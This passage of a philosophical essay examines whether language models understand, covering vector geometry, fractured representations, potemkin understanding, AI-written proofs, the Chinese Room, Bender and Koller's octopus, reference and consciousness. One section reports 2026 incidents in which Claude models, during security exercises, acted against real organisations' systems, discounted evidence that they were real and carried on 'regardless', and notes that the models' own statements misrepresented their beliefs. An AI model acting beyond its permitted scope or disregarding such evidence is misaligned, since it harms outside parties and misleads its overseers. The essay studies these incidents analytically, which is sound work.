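They saw something similar in image classifiers they had trained with two-dimensional vectors. Trucks were between cars and ships in one classifier, and between cars and horses in another. The two did about equally well on new images, but their probabilities differed considerably (a divergence of about 1.1), so this is an example of similar performance, not nearly identical outputs.

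The result still leaves a link between structure and behaviour. Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter way to compare outputs, which gives weight even to very improbable answers, and prove that models close by this standard must have similar vectors. The order of the arrows affects the probabilities of the wrong answers, but those probabilities are too small to influence ordinary measures. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks were closer by the stricter standard and had more similar vectors, which fits the finding that larger models' vectors tend to have the same neighbours. These results concern only the last layer, and there are no comparable theorems yet for earlier layers.

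### Two skulls

Two networks can differ internally even when their outputs are practically the same for every possible input. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input.

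The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. From each set of 15, they chose their favourites, which a program then varied. Kumar and colleagues used the standard training method for neural networks to train the second network, from random weights, to copy the first one's picture. The two pictures look identical.

Each unit also produces a value for every point, so the researchers could draw a picture of what each unit computes. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the copy, the units' pictures are a jumble, and symmetry appears only in the final output. Changing one weight in the bred network might open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the copy distorted the picture meaninglessly. Kumar and colleagues call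 the copy's representation "fractured" because it stores the same information in separate pieces, and "entangled" because those pieces interfere with one another.

The copy might look jumbled only because the researchers examined single units. If it stored symmetry along some combination of units, rotating the space would reveal it. So the researchers also examined the most important combinations and changed the weights in random directions, which doesn't depend on any choice of axes. The copy's output still broke down, while the bred network's output still varied in an orderly way.

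An ability theorist who considers only what the two networks draw has to rate them equally. One who also considers what they could easily learn to draw next can prefer the bred network, as Kumar and colleagues do. They think it represents the skull's symmetry, while the copy has only memorised the symmetry's effects. The difference may be partly due to how the bred network arose, since visitors picked pictures over many generations and may have favoured networks that varied in appealing ways.

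The idea that large language models are fractured in this way is a hypothesis. Kumar and colleagues offer a hint that it may be true. They report that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals every time. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and they acknowledge that such errors are harder to find in newer models, but add that a model could stop making them and remain fractured inside, as the copied skull shows. Behaviour alone therefore couldn't settle whether a language model is fractured, and current tools can't draw its complete output as one picture.

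### What are the distances for?

The remaining objection, the teleological argument, is that a similarity creates meaning only if it has the right function in the system. A street map represents a city because people use it to find their way there, while a crack in the pavement with exactly the same shape represents nothing. The function of a language model is to predict the next word, so any resemblance between its vectors and the world would not represent anything either.

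Søgaard answers with the philosopher Nicholas Shea's definition of an exploitable correspondence. A correspondence is exploitable if the system is systematically sensitive to a relation among its own states, and if the matching relation in the world matters to the system. Søgaard thinks language models meet both conditions. They use the distances and differences between their vectors to draw inferences and complete analogies, and their success depends on getting the corresponding relations in the world right.

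Shea also requires that the correspondence directly explain the system's performance. On this point, Søgaard cites studies in which language models did better on various tasks the more their vectors resembled those of models for other languages, or the structure of databases of facts. The philosopher Frances Egan objects that what counts as a direct explanation depends partly on which explanation people find simplest, and that what people find simple shouldn't determine what a state means. She would rely instead on the system's proper function, which is roughly what it is there to do.

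Søgaard thinks models can pass that test as well. He accepts that their function is, in a sense, to predict the next word. But a model can't memorise all its training text, so it has to guess well, and he argues that its vectors are structured as they are because this helps it guess. The resemblance to the world would then be no accident, and disrupting it should damage the model's performance. He also notes that a language model's function is ambiguous, because training rewards predicting words, but developers also choose which models to keep based on what they can do.

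This is a good answer to the comparison with the crack, since nothing in the pavement depends on the crack's shape. It is less convincing about what the vectors represent. The studies Søgaard cites mostly report correlations, and Nielsen and colleagues' construction shows that good performance doesn't require any one arrangement of vectors. It also remains possible, as Williams suggests, that the vectors for colour words help a model because they mirror how people write about colours. The model would then be using a real correspondence, but with texts rather than with colours. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need cases in which the structure of the texts differs from the structure of the world, and would have to test which one explains the model's success.

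## Must a representation be used before it counts as understanding?

A woman whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation may still misapply it. For example, when the distance between two planets doubles, she may halve the force between them instead of dividing it by four. If understanding depended only on what her brain encodes, she would understand the law as well as anyone.

### Understanding as ability

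On the ability account, the woman doesn't understand the law because she can't use it. Chen and colleagues trace this account partly to Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that a word's meaning is its use in a language. Other philosophers have extended the idea to understanding, so that a person understands "bottle" if they can use the word appropriately in different contexts. Wittgenstein denied that this requires any particular representation in the head.

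An ability is hard to confirm from performance because it covers far more cases than anyone can observe. In Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a pupil learns to count up in twos and does so correctly as far as 1000. He then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and believes he is going on in the same way. His numbers up to 1000 fit both the rule "add 2" and a rule that switches to adding 4 after 1000. Performance can also fail to show an ability, as it would if the woman could apply Newton's law but panicked in tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that these limits are one reason to look inside a system, since its workings may indicate what it would do in untried cases.

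### What a state has to do

A middle position keeps the internal state and adds a condition about what the state does. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together enough for a system to represent something, *X*:

- A state of the system carries information about *X*.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to *X*, meaning behaviour that small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt.
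- The state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

The first condition uses the mathematical notion of mutual information:

*I*(*X*, *R*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *R*)

*H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X*, and *H*(*X* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once the state *R* is known. If "bank" is equally likely to mean a riverside or a financial institution, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If a state indicates the right sense 90% of the time, 0.47 bits remain, so the state carries 0.53 bits of information. Carrying information is an easy condition to meet, since even an untrained network's vectors carry information about the text. The other three conditions exclude most such cases. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink the printer used, but it doesn't represent the ink for a traveller who uses the map only to find streets.

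Yetman requires robust behaviour, which need not be successful. A traveller who holds a map of Toronto with north pointing south will get lost wherever she goes, but it is still a map of Toronto. Similarly, the woman who always halves the force can have a brain state that represents Newton's law, even though she misuses it. Yetman takes no position on whether representing something amounts to understanding it.

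There is a good reason to separate what a state represents from how someone uses it. Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* discusses a person who tries to find their way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon. If use alone determined what a map represents, this would be a map of Brussels, and nobody could misuse a map. Similarly, the woman misapplies Newton's law only if something other than her present mistakes determines that her brain encodes that law.

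Williams adopts a stricter requirement, that a match in structure must help explain the system's success. To meet it, the system must also be sensitive to the relations among its own states. Suppose the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in colour, and the pattern of colours happens to match something in the person's surroundings. The colours represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them.

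Language models seem to respond to some relations among their vectors. Williams describes an experiment in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that adding one vector changed a model's answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The same vector worked for many other countries, turning "China" into "Beijing", though in 37% of cases it had no effect.

Whether a match explains a language model's success also depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it, and people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw. A model that answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to state facts but succeeded if its task is to predict text. Williams thinks a model's task depends on its training. The first stage rewards probable text, true or not, while later training on people's judgements can reward answers for being correct.

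He also proposes a way to find out whether a model uses the structure of the world or only the structure of texts. The two differ for countries such as Australia, which writers may mention more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra. Researchers could adjust a model's vectors to match either the true capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves its performance more. Y. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) ran part of this test. When they pushed two models' vectors for cities away from the cities' true coordinates, the models became worse at naming the countries. But they didn't test the rival explanation by changing how well the vectors matched the word statistics.

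### Defining a concept without being able to apply it

Language models can resemble the woman who encodes the law but misapplies it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, report that GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. They call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages said to have hidden the lack of real ones.

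Mancoridis and colleagues base their definition of potemkin understanding on the way we test people. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that assigns 1 to everything it counts as a correct use and 0 to everything else, and *f*∗ is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A short test can therefore be enough to show that a person understands a concept. A set of questions is a keystone if *f*∗ is the only human interpretation that gets them all right, and no smaller set has this property. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers a keystone correctly but its interpretation is not *f*∗.

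Wittgenstein's pupil could pass a keystone test for counting in twos without understanding the rule, and teachers can ignore him only because real pupils don't make his mistake. We can't assume that models don't make mistakes like his. If they misunderstand in ways that people never do, an exam that works for people may be poor evidence of what models understand.

To look for potemkins, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. A model that defined a concept correctly then had to apply it.

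| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Write an example that meets certain constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues scaled the first rate so that 1 means guessing, which makes it twice the share of wrong answers. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 28% of answers were wrong, not 55%. Performance also varied widely between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the writing tasks and Qwen2-VL failed 62%.

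The design depends on the assumption that a person who can define a concept can also use it. Teachers know plenty of students who can recite a definition but can't do much else with it. Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledged this and repeated the analysis with a stricter keystone that also required correct answers to some of the classification questions. This improved the results only modestly. But they then counted a model as understanding a concept only if it answered ten further questions correctly, and a model that is right 90% of the time gets all ten right only 35% of the time.

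The tasks might also be too hard for people. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but giving people the same tasks would be a stronger reply. Some of the literary failures may have more to do with tokens than with concepts, since tokens don't directly show how words sound, but that can't explain the failures in game theory.

A second test needs no human markers. A model answers a question, writes and answers new questions about the same concept, and then marks its own answers. In one example, Claude correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered "third cousins", but marked this answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues count such cases as potemkins because either the answer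 or the marking must be wrong. They report a rate of 0.62 (again scaled so that 1 means guessing) and call it a lower bound, since a model can also approve its own wrong answers. But contradictions can come from slips in reasoning as well as misunderstood concepts, so the figure isn't strictly a lower bound on misunderstanding.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. Its tests can't establish this because they examined only the models' answers. A model could have a single representation of slant rhyme that it uses when defining the term but not when writing verse. To find out, researchers would have to change that representation and see whether both the definitions and the verse changed.

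The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the failure rates are a poor guide to current systems. But the argument about keystones doesn't depend on those rates. However well a model does on an exam written for people, we still need evidence that it doesn't fail in ways the exam wasn't designed to catch.

### Proofs that nobody had written

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The theorem concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, they are

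determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

For larger tables, both are sums of a huge number of products, but the determinant has a shortcut. Under the theorem, the permanent has no such shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it eventually exceeds any fixed power of the table's size as the table grows. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

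The systems can't have retrieved these proofs from memory, because no proof was known. Even a sceptic who sees language models as giant look-up tables has to accept that they combined what they had learned into something new. Chen and colleagues note that researchers often treat success on cases unlike the training examples as a sign of understanding, and a problem that experts had failed to solve for over forty years is an extreme case of this kind.

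The potemkin objection applies less to the proofs than to exam results. An exam uses a few questions to estimate how someone would do on the rest, whereas a proof is itself the result being assessed, and Lean can check it without assuming anything about how people or models go wrong. But the objection still applies if we infer from the proof that the system understands the surrounding mathematics. We would expect a person who had proved the theorem to be able to explain it and answer easier questions about it, but whether a model can do so has to be tested.

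An especially revealing question would be which step of the proof fails in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In that arithmetic, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A correct proof must therefore use a feature of ordinary numbers that this arithmetic lacks. A mathematician who understood the proof could find the step that uses it and explain why the argument fails without it. On the ability account, a system that could answer many questions like this would understand the proof.

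Someone who holds an internal account of understanding would still want to know how a system found a correct proof, since it might have worked from a compact idea or tried an enormous number of combinations and kept what passed checking. It also matters whether we are asking about the model alone or the model with a proof checker, because the two together may be able to do things that the model can't do alone.

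### Misreading a situation or disregarding it

In 2026, several Claude models acted against real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed most of this behaviour to the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. On this reading, the models had misunderstood their input.

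Anthropic revised this judgement in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and that Anthropic should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about its beliefs. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

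The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of information the model had received during the incident, without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of these items to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly said that the evidence pointed to a real system in only 1% of its steps. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72%, and ignored the question of whether the system was real in 27%. So the model could recognise the evidence, but mostly didn't do so during its task.

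The comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while nobody had asked Mythos 5. Its instructions had also given it a reason to expect a simulation. Suppose it started with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each sign of reality was four times as likely on the real internet. Three independent signs would multiply the odds of reality by 64, so a simulation would still be more likely, but a fourth sign would make reality more likely. These signs aren't independent, since a good simulation would produce many of them together. But Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions and never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

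If a false belief caused the behaviour, correcting the belief should have stopped it. The researchers reran the model from a point just before it committed to its plan, with added evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it acted outside the exercise about as often as before, in roughly 45% of runs. In one run, it said that this looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

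Disregard seems to explain only part of this behavior. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never carried out its original plan, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So the model did use the distinction between real and simulated, but only when there was no room for doubt. The evidence fits a mixture of the two explanations, in which the model read the signs in a biased way and gave too little weight to the chance that it was wrong.

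Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When asked, it said 89% of the time that its target was a real company, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission. Adding evidence that the company was real hardly changed how often it acted against the target (69% and 67%). A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading. The model had understood what the target was, and its behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission.

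Anthropic also looked for doubts that Mythos 5 hadn't expressed. It used natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's vectors in sentences. At 44 of the 234 steps where the model's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated, the autoencoders' descriptions presented them as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the descriptions can be false. Even an accurate description would show only that the information was present. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a 10-point scale that Anthropic uses for a later model. A state scores 6 or more only if the readings connect it to a concrete choice, which is a causal-role criterion like Yetman's. But cheema complains that the published scores don't indicate how much the state changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

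Anthropic's reruns changed the text that Mythos 5 read. A more direct test would keep the text the same and steer the model's vectors from "simulated" towards "real", by no more than they vary naturally. If the model then stopped, its actions had depended on a mistaken reading of its situation. If it carried on, the researchers would need to check that the steering had worked, for example by asking the model whether its actions could affect real people. A model that answered yes and still carried on would be using the information to describe its situation but not to decide what to do. Similarly, after an intervention, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called a Spanish passage French but continued it in Spanish.

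## Does understanding need contact with the world, or conscious experience?

Some philosophers would deny that a model understands a situation even if it represented the situation correctly and used that representation in everything it did. Some of them think its words lack a connection to the things they are supposed to be about. Others think understanding requires conscious experience.

### The Chinese Room

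In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) attacked the claim that certain computer programs of the 1970s literally understood stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers conclude he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't say so. A program from Roger Schank's group at Yale could draw the same conclusion because it also had general information about restaurants.

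Searle imagines sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. The people outside know that one batch is information about restaurants, another is a story and a third is a set of questions. He follows the rules and hands back the symbols they specify. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know which symbols mean "hamburger".

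His target is "strong AI", the view that running the right program is enough for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises his reasoning in three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system that runs it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run this program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

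According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the system, like a computer's processor, and the whole system, including the rules and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do every step in his head. He would then contain the whole system but still wouldn't know the Chinese for "hamburger".

But part of a person's brain may do things that the person can't. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that our brains solve equations when we catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve them on paper. David Cole adds that the answers in Chinese wouldn't be the man's own. If someone asked in Chinese about breakfast, the reply might describe a meal he never ate. Any understanding created by running the program would belong to something with different memories and opinions, so the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't rule it out.

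A supporter of AI can therefore reject the first step as too strong, because running a program might create understanding without giving it to whoever runs it. This blocks the argument but gives no reason to think the room contains a second mind. Searle objects that the only evidence for one is the quality of the answers, and he disputes that good answers are enough.

Searle's argument applies to a language model's internal representations too. With enough time, a person could calculate a model's vectors by hand without knowing that one direction stood for Texas and another for a riverbank. So better evidence about those vectors would not persuade him that the model understands. He accepts that machines can understand, since he regards people as machines, but he thinks a machine would need the same causal powers as a brain, and that no program provides these by itself.

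John Searle argued that connecting the Chinese room to a camera wouldn't help the man inside understand Chinese, because the camera's signals would reach him as more meaningless symbols. Jerry Fodor replied that the right causal connections to the world could give a computer beliefs about it. A man with a rule book may provide the wrong kind of connection, but it doesn't follow that every kind would fail.

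### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can use it to communicate. Understanding an expression means working out *i* from *e*. But *i* usually concerns something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants someone to open. They argue that a system that learns only from text gets *e* without *i*.

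In their example, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable between the islands and learns to predict one speaker's replies from the patterns in their messages. Then it cuts the cable and answers the other speaker itself. It manages small talk well, and when she describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it sends "Cool idea, great job!", a reply it has often seen after similar messages. But when a bear attacks and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it can't help her.

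Bender and Koller sent the plea about the bear to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They argued that this arithmetic problem was beyond "any pure LM", a system trained only to predict text.

Later models have proved both predictions wrong. Current models give sensible advice about bears, and models trained only to predict text can add much larger numbers than three and five. Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models also reliably pass short Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell from a text conversation whether the other party is a person. Bender and Koller predicted failure only on a "sufficiently sensitive" test, so a longer or harder test might still support their prediction.

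Bender and Koller's argument doesn't apply to systems that learn from more than text, such as photographs or examples with labelled meanings, so it probably doesn't cover most current chatbots. But this additional training doesn't explain the models' arithmetic, which they can learn from text alone. Bender and Koller also accept that some text contains clues to its meaning. Computer code, for example, often comes with tests that pair inputs with correct outputs, though Bender and Koller think a learner would need special equipment to interpret them. Ordinary text contains similar material, such as worked sums, and language models learned from it without such equipment.

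None of this explains how the octopus's word "coconut" could be about coconuts. The octopus has never seen a coconut and couldn't tell one from a mango. Bender and Koller could say that giving good advice about bears doesn't require understanding, as they are prepared to say about accurate translation. But if they said this about every task, no success with text could count against their argument. It would then concern only what connects words to things, and nothing models have done since 2020 has refuted that part.

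### Reference without senses

People often talk about things they have never encountered. Saul Kripke explained this by proposing that someone gives a thing its name and other speakers pass the name on in a chain. A person who knows only that Feynman was some physicist can still refer to him, even if most of their other beliefs about him are false. Mandelkern and Linzen apply this idea to language models, as Millière and Buckner explain. The people who wrote the training text were connected to Feynman by such a chain, so a model that learned the name from their text may be connected to him too.

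Kripke also required speakers to intend to use a name for the same thing as the people they learned it from, and it is unclear whether language models intend anything. Millière and Buckner describe several replies from 2025. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can replace the intention, because developers build models to continue past patterns of use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement, partly because people can refer to things involuntarily. Emma Borg thinks the inherited links give a model's sentences their ordinary meaning but don't give the model conscious understanding.

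Chains of earlier use don't explain as easily how new names refer to things. A language model can draw a picture out of typed characters and give its parts names that no earlier speaker has used for them. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that we may credit a model with the intentions needed for reference if doing so best explains its behaviour.

Even where a causal chain links a model's words to things in the world, it may explain only what the words are about, not whether the model understands them. A photocopy of a letter about Feynman is also about Feynman, but the photocopier doesn't understand the letter.

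Mollo and Millière instead appeal to functions acquired in training. The usual illustration is a frog whose brain enters a certain state in response to flies, and occasionally to bees. If the state represented whatever caused it, it would represent flies or bees, and the frog could never be wrong. Many philosophers say the state represents flies because evolution selected it for detecting them, so the frog is mistaken when a bee triggers it.

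Mollo and Millière argue that training can give a model's internal states functions, as evolution did for the frog's. Predicting the next word seems to select only for states that track words, but later training on people's preferences also rewards factual accuracy. If a state survives this training because it helps the model get facts about rivers right, it acquires the function of carrying information about rivers. A model therefore needs neither images nor a body to represent the world. A body might still help with words for movement, where models' ratings have differed most consistently from people's. But people can reward only what they believe to be true, so the state's function might be to track their opinions about rivers.

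Søgaard thinks structure alone can also provide a weak kind of reference. Researchers have built bilingual dictionaries by aligning the word vectors of two languages, without any translated examples. Simple maps can also connect vectors for words with vectors for images. He calls this reference weak because it links words to other representations of the world, not to the world directly. Even if his reply to Newman's objection succeeds, vision and language models match mostly on broad categories, so structure alone may not pick out one particular thing.

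### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment creates a problem for every account on which understanding depends only on what is inside a system. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps, which looks and tastes like water, has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Suppose nobody on either planet has discovered chemistry. A woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth have the same thoughts in the same words, and their brains are in the same state, ignoring the water in them. Yet the woman on Earth means H₂O by "water", while her double means XYZ.

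Now suppose each planet trains a language model before anyone discovers chemistry. People on both planets have written the same texts, and the models start with the same weights, so the trained models are identical. "The bank flooded" produces the same vectors in both, though the sentence is about a different liquid on each planet. If someone gives the Earth model a message from Twin Earth, the model's state will be exactly as close to any internal ideal as it would be if the same message came from Earth. If the model takes the message to be about H₂O, it is wrong about the liquid, and no one could detect the error by measuring its vectors.

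A defender of the similarity account could reply that understanding requires only what the two models share, such as representing water as the clear liquid that fills rivers. By this standard, the Earth model understands the message, and it can still infer that the ground is wet. The reply is less convincing for names. A reader who takes a message about one Ana to be about another has misunderstood it, even if they picture the scene perfectly. The alternative is to add the reader's history or surroundings to the definition, but then understanding no longer depends only on what is inside the reader.

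Chen and colleagues give a more everyday example. An AI therapist learns about a patient called Alex from their conversations. It has never interacted with a second patient called Alex, but conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same state. Anyone who thinks the AI understands only the first Alex is treating its history as part of its understanding.

### Identical copies with different histories

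Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of meaning a language model might have. Inferential meaning consists of relations between expressions, such as "buying a car" implying "buying a vehicle." Referential meaning connects expressions to the world, either through the model's internal structure or through its links to speakers and things outside it.

Piantadosi and Hill credit models only with inferential meaning. They don't consider this a great loss, since "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" have meaning even though they don't refer to anything obvious. Patrick Butlin thinks chatbots can also refer to things, because they learn about the world from the people they talk to. Søgaard finds five positions in the literature and adds a sixth.

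| Position | Inferential meaning | Reference through internal structure | Reference through outside links | Defended by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Søgaard, in earlier work |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Mandelkern and Linzen |
| 5 | Yes | No | Only for chatbots | Butlin; Mollo and Millière |
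| 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Søgaard |

Søgaard argues that a model without inferential meaning would have had to memorise every inference it makes, but models can draw inferences from text they have never seen. He suspects that sceptics who deny models any meaning object only to the claim that models' words refer to things in the world.

He also thinks that outside links alone are too weak a test of understanding. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same links to the writers of its training text as a good model. Suppose also that two models trained on the same text complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because of "slams" and the other because of "Benny". Their outside links are the same, but the first seems to understand the sentence better.

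Søgaard argues against reserving reference for chatbots by considering identical models. Suppose a language model is already so good at dialogue that training it to be a chatbot changes none of its weights. The original model and the chatbot are then identical, but on Butlin's view only the chatbot understands language. If people keep copying both until there are thousands of identical models, only some of them will understand language, which Søgaard finds absurd.

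Twin Earth makes this seem less absurd, because there too identical states are about different things. But people on Earth and Twin Earth live among different liquids, whereas these two models learned from the same text about the same world and differ only in a procedure that changed nothing. Mollo and Millière could reply that the procedure tested the weights and kept them, as evolution can preserve a trait without altering it. That might give the chatbot's states a new function, but it is a much weaker reason to say that the chatbot understands more, since the two models would answer every question alike and by the same internal steps.

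Søgaard's own position allows some differences between identical models. He suggests that internal structure fixes the meaning of colour words, while chains of speakers fix who a proper name refers to. Two identical models from different communities could therefore use "Ana" for different women. This difference is easier to accept because the models could understand their sentences equally well and still be talking about different people.

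### Does grasping a thought require consciousness?

In 2010, Searle said the conclusion of his argument was that running a program isn't enough for consciousness or for intentionality, the property of being about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument doesn't directly support the part about consciousness. Even if the man in the room doesn't understand, he might be missing something other than consciousness, such as a connection between the symbols and the things they refer to, like hamburgers.

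The philosopher David Bourget offered a different reason in 2017. A person who has never seen colours can believe that ripe tomatoes are red, because others have told her, without fully grasping what she believes. Bourget thinks her lack of conscious colour experience explains this better than any limit on the inferences she can draw. Chen and colleagues give a milder example. Someone may know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, but understand it far better after seeing a bowling ball beside a peppercorn.

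Experience might matter only as a way of acquiring the right representation. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have to experience love to form an internal model of it, but that understanding love consists in having the model. A system that acquired the same model another way wouldn't need the experience. Bourget's example of a person who has never seen colours also supports only a limited conclusion about language. She may lack something when she reads "red", but she still understands English, and most of what she reads doesn't depend on how colours look.

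The feeling of understanding is also an unreliable guide to whether someone understands. People often feel that they understand how something works until they try to explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary person who answers "12" when asked for the sum of 5 and 7, but who consciously experiences hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If experience determined what this person understood, they would have misunderstood a question they answered correctly. Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness can accept that feelings mislead, because something can be necessary for understanding without being a reliable sign of it.

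Unconscious processing can be intelligent too. Daniel Tammet can produce thousands of digits of pi, and he experiences colours from which he can tell the next digit. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that unconscious computation probably produces both the digit and the colour.

Philosophers also imagine "zombies", beings that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. If understanding required experience, a zombie could teach chemistry for forty years without understanding any of it, and nobody could tell. Natural selection couldn't favour real understanding over the zombie's version, since both lead to the same behaviour. Searle replies to a similar objection that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do.

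If understanding requires consciousness, current language models probably don't understand anything. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that these models are unlikely to be conscious. Some researchers think consciousness depends on biological processes such as metabolism, so only living things can have it. Others think a computer could be conscious, but transformers lack features that leading theories require, such as feedback loops and a "global workspace" through which different parts of a mind share information. The workspace objection is now weaker, because Anthropic used the Jacobian lens in 2026 and concluded that some representations in language models form such a workspace. Even if they do, that would satisfy only one disputed theory of consciousness.

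Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that we are justified in attributing beliefs and intentions to language models without first settling what happens inside them. Millière and Buckner explain that the argument starts from our ordinary practice of saying that a chatbot answered a question, and holds that answering presupposes beliefs and intentions. But ordinary speech is weak evidence, since people also say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, as Searle pointed out. In one survey, 67% of US adults attributed at least some consciousness to ChatGPT, a view few specialists would accept.

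### Understanding and moral status

Whether a model understands us and whether we can wrong it are separate questions. A newborn baby doesn't understand sentences, but it can suffer, which is enough to give us duties towards it. A program could understand Ana's sentence by the standards of the ability or similarity account and still feel nothing, in which case it would have no experiences that we could make worse.

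The questions are more closely connected if understanding requires experience. Chen and colleagues raise the issue of obligations to sentient machines only for accounts on which it does. On such an account, a model that understood would have to be conscious, but it might not be able to suffer, since grasping that a bank has flooded need not feel pleasant or unpleasant. A model that didn't understand might still have experiences. A robot might have a dog's level of consciousness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, without understanding any language.
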